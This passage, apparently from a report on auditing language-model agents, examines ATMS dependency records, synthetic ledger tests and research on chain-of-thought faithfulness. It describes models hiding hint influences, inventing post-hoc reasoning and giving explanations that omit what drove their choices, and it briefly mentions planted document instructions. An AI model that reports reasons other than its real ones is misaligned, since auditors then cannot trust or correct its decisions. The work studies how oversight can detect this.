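An auditor who reads the label {T, S}, {C, M} for the release of version 12 will conclude that the release still has enough support after T fails, because the trial (C) and the monitoring (M) are sufficient without the tests. Her conclusion depends on four premises about the record from which the ATMS computed the label:

1. The record contains every assumption that matters to the decision.
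2. It distinguishes assumptions that the decision needs together from assumptions that would each be enough alone.
3. Whenever the same statement comes up again, the program recognises it as the same.
4. The recorded reasons are the ones that led the agent to its conclusion.

If all four conditions hold, the label shows which failures should make the auditor revisit the decision. The proofs about labels don't establish any of these conditions, because they take the reported justifications as given. Nothing guarantees the conditions for a language-model agent. In GDE, by contrast, an engineer secured the first three by describing the circuit, and the fourth held automatically because the program that derived each prediction also recorded the derivation.

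### How errors in the record spread

*AutoResearch* includes a direct test of what happens when the first two premises fail. Its Transactional Research Ledger stores links from evidence to claims and from claims to the statements in a draft paper. When someone rejects a piece of evidence, the ledger has to block every statement that has lost its support. The developers generated artificial research projects, each with eight claims and about fourteen pieces of evidence, so they knew the correct links. They then damaged the links, rejected some evidence, and counted the invalid statements that the ledger left standing. Each row of the table is based on 100 projects:

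| Damage to the record | Invalid statements left standing |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| Half of all joint reasons recorded as alternatives | 45.4% |
| All joint reasons recorded as alternatives | 57.1% |
| 10% false links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 61.2% |

Missing links do so much damage because a failure often has to pass along several links to reach a statement. Suppose a statement rests on a claim, the claim on a result, and the result on raw data. If each of the three links has an independent 5 per cent chance of being absent, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and in that case the statement will still be accepted after the data fail.

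If an agent records joint reasons as alternatives, no link is missing, but a claim that needs two results survives the loss of either. For the cautious operator who requires both the tests and the trial, the correct label {T, S, C, M} would become {T}, {S}, {C}, {M}. If each assumption has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the release should lose its support in about 18.5 per cent of cases, but the program would withdraw it only if all four assumptions failed together, about once in 160,000 cases.

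A false link records an alternative line of support that doesn't exist. If the program records the release notes as sufficient evidence of safety, it still treats the release as supported after both real lines of evidence fail. In a flat list where every item must hold, the same false link would only cause false alarms.

The algorithms did not cause the errors. In another test, a Doyle-style system and an ATMS both matched the reference answer for all 3,600 rejections of evidence. Only 900 of these used the correct links. For the other 2,700, the developers computed the reference answer from the same damaged links they gave the systems, so these matches show only that both systems correctly followed the links they were given.

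The ledger also cannot detect missing links. In a third test, the developers left out about 40 per cent of the links between claims and their true evidence, then rejected all of that evidence. Afterwards, 40.7 per cent of the claims were still wrongly accepted, but the ledger's count of such claims was zero.

All these data are synthetic, and the developers chose the mix of claims arbitrarily, so the percentages are not estimates for real agents. The developers also passed 13 real corrections to scientific software through the ledger without errors, but they supplied the links themselves. They have planned but not yet run a study of links recorded by real agents, with at least 60 corrections and independent annotators.

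For that study, the developers wrote rules for deciding how reasons combine. An annotator imagines that one piece of evidence has proved invalid while everything else stays the same, and asks what would have to happen to the claim. Evidence counts as a separate support if it would be enough alone to support the claim. It belongs to a group if the group is enough but no member is. It is a required premise if no line of support works without it. Annotators could still disagree about whether a repeat of an experiment is an alternative to the original, a necessary second half, or merely a reason for more confidence. If they often disagree, the developers will take this as a sign that the categories are unclear.

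A program could avoid judging which reasons are necessary by treating them all as necessary. In the developers' tests, such a program found every claim that had lost its support, provided the links were complete. But it also withdrew 30.3 per cent of the claims that had another sufficient line of support.

### Assumptions nobody states

De Kleer warned that it can be difficult for the problem solver or its designer to work out which assumptions to create. For a circuit, the designer can start from a list of components. An agent that releases software may assume that it tested the same build it released, that the customers in the trial resemble the rest, and that nobody changed the database in between. It may never record these assumptions, and an auditor could keep adding to the list indefinitely.

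Some assumptions become apparent only when they fail. One of the 13 corrections was to TabPFN, a program that makes predictions from tables of data. In the developers' test case, the correction changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206. Anyone who had used the first figure was assuming that the old version calculated it correctly, but few people would have listed this among their reasons.

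Leaving out an assumption makes a decision look better supported than it is. If the agent never mentions the configuration server behind both lines of evidence for version 12, the auditor will think the two lines are independent. Even dependencies that a user has spelled out can go unrecorded. Tether captured only 66 per cent of those described in a session after the check.

An auditor can ask the agent what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can edit an input so that their own decision changes. Larger models succeeded more often and were more likely to edit the evidence that people considered important. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, the edits were smaller and closer to human judgement, but less likely to change the decision. An answer that seems sensible to an auditor may therefore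 be a worse guide to what the agent relied on.

She can also change the agent's inputs and run it again, which doesn't require trusting its explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this method with a program called CHIVE. CHIVE collects 30 responses to a prompt, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The program then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. Each case costs one or two dollars.

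In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range for the inputs 10 and 2, typically as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma's answers had apparently depended on the assumption that the names described the range, which few auditors would have thought to record.

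For version 12, the auditor could rerun the agent without the test report. If it still releases the program, the tests may have been irrelevant, or the trial may have been enough without them. To find out which, she has to remove reports in combination. Four reports have 16 combinations, which take 480 runs at 30 runs each. Ten reports would take 30,720 runs. If the agent releases the program even with no reports, a label for its behaviour would be {{}}, because the decision needed none of the evidence. The ATMS label could still be {{T, S}, {C, M}}, since it describes what supports the conclusion, not what the agent would do.

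Such tests find only the influences that someone thinks to vary, and the results can be hard to interpret. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model may replace missing information with its own general knowledge, or change its answer because a comma was deleted. The auditor therefore also needs to try some harmless edits, to see how often they change the decision.

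### One statement in several wordings

De Kleer's rule that equal statements must share a node is easy to follow when every statement has a fixed form, such as x = 6. But an agent may write "the monitoring is reliable" once and "the dashboards are accurate" later. If the program creates the assumption M for the first sentence and M′ for the second, the deletion of version 11 may get the label {C, M′} instead of {C, M}. When an engineer reports that the monitoring was faulty, the program rejects M, but the deletion keeps its support.

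This mistake also spoils comparisons between decisions. M may no longer appear to be the assumption most decisions share, because some of them now list M′ instead. The program can detect the clash between copying staging's settings and rebuilding staging only if it has a record that S and N exclude each other. A source that appears under two names can also look like two independent sources.

The opposite mistake is to merge statements that differ. In the purchasing example, the certificate belonged to another company with a similar name. If the program used one node for both companies, it would treat evidence about either as evidence about the other. A language model that matches sentences by meaning can make both kinds of mistake. Loosening the standard for a match prevents some splits but causes more false mergers.

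*AutoResearch* cautiously treats a substantially reworded claim as a new record. Someone then has to link the new record to its evidence again, and may miss a link.

### Do stated reasons drive the answer?

Many models write out a chain of thought as they work towards an answer. This text is an obvious source of justifications for an ATMS, provided it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

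In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

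Across 10,276 such cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate was only 35.5 per cent when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer. If an ATMS took its justifications from a chain of thought that omitted the professor, no label would contain an assumption about the professor's opinion, so withdrawing that opinion would change nothing in the record.

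These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave 82.6 per cent. Young adapted a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8 per cent, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit.

An auditor who sees only the agent's final explanation learns much less than one who also sees its chain of thought. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and none of the final answers.

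A model may also write out reasons after its answer is effectively settled. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought matters. They let the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

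V(s) is the probability of that answer after the text s, Q(s, a) is the probability after step a is added, and A(s, a) is the step's importance. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference, but after the second the model found a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text alone, especially when the final answer was correct.

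Du and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories about people's conduct and asked it to judge who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one stated reasoning step that clearly affected the answer. With a hint, the share fell to 15 per cent.

A step can be logically necessary even when its measured importance is zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. The conclusion still depends on each part of the expression, so an ATMS should record those parts. Measured importance can reveal an influence that the text omits, but it cannot replace a justification.

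According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation and found cases in which the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer. An ATMS would store these invented reasons like any others.

Stated reasons are still informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, decide questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their decisions. Five other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, for comparison, eliminates a quarter of the errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a stronger model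 that had made the same decision, so they seem to contain information that an outsider lacks.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A label based on its first explanation would include the principle about active measures but omit the victims' sex, which evidently affected the choice.

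Researchers are also looking inside models for signs of unfaithful reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate changes between a model's layers into words and train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from those descriptions. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model. But when Karvonen and colleagues tested three existing tools that read a model's internal activity, none helped another model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour.

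### What software can log and what someone must judge

A record for auditors has to distinguish influence from support. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A false memory can likewise cause an action while supporting nothing. They therefore describe two views of an agent's run. The process view includes causes and the order of events. The support view includes links such as support, contradiction and derivation. If content from a source reached a claim but the record doesn't show whether it supports or undermines the claim, the support view marks the link only as a "candidate".

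Software can log many events in the process view as they happen. Support depends on what statements mean, so a person or a model has to judge it. For the release of version 12, the division would be:

| Premise | Software can log | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant assumption is recorded | The agent opened the test report | What else the agent took for granted |
| Joint reasons are distinct from alternatives | The agent had both the test report and the trial report | Whether either report is enough |
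| The same statement is recognised | Two steps used the same file | Whether two sentences mean the same thing |
| The recorded reasons produced the decision | The agent read the trial report before the release | Whether the agent would have decided differently without it |

Engineers can replace some judgements with logged facts. If the build system stores a digital fingerprint of each build, a program can check that the agent tested the build it released, so nobody has to assume it. Rerunning the agent without the trial report provides measurements for the last row, although someone still has to decide whether the test was fair.

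The record should also show how each link came about, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call its provenance origin. An auditor has good reason to trust a logged file access more than a "supports" link proposed by the agent whose decision she is checking. If both appear as the same kind of arrow in a graph, or as the same kind of antecedent in a justification, she can't tell them apart.

### When adequate reasons are enough

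One might reply that an audit needs only adequate reasons for a decision, whatever caused it. Even if a mathematician arrives at a theorem by a lucky guess, readers need to check only the proof. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation of its own decision as an argument for people to evaluate, not as an account of how the model reached it. PIEQ likewise checks the argument for a repair, regardless of why the model proposed the repair.

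This reply makes the fourth premise unnecessary but not the other three. An argument for releasing version 12 is adequate only if it includes every assumption it needs and combines them correctly. The program also has to recognise those assumptions elsewhere, or it won't detect when one fails. Someone must still evaluate the argument, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

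Adequate reasons are enough when the auditor wants to know whether a decision should stand. To decide whether customers can keep using version 12, she needs to know whether the tests or the trial still support its safety. It doesn't matter if the agent actually released it because a manager sounded impatient. She can also use adequate reasons to find which conclusions still have support after a source fails and which she needs to check again.

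An agent's recorded dependencies are not enough to predict its behaviour. If the agent released version 12 because the manager was impatient, it may release version 13 without any tests, and nobody could predict this from the label for version 12. GPT-5.2's principle would have justified staying on course in both versions of the dilemma, but the model followed it in only one. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

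Causes also matter when someone suspects an improper influence. An applicant refused a benefit may want to know whether nationality affected the decision. It could have done so even if a lawful reason would have justified the refusal. To investigate, the auditor could change only the nationality in the application and see whether the agent's decisions change.

If an attacker has planted false instructions in a document, the auditor needs to find every decision the document influenced, including those the agent justified with good reasons that never mention it. Support links would miss the latter. Logs of which runs had the document in the agent's context are a better starting point, though they will include decisions the document didn't affect. If she can reconstruct the other inputs, she can rerun the logged decisions without the document to see which ones change.
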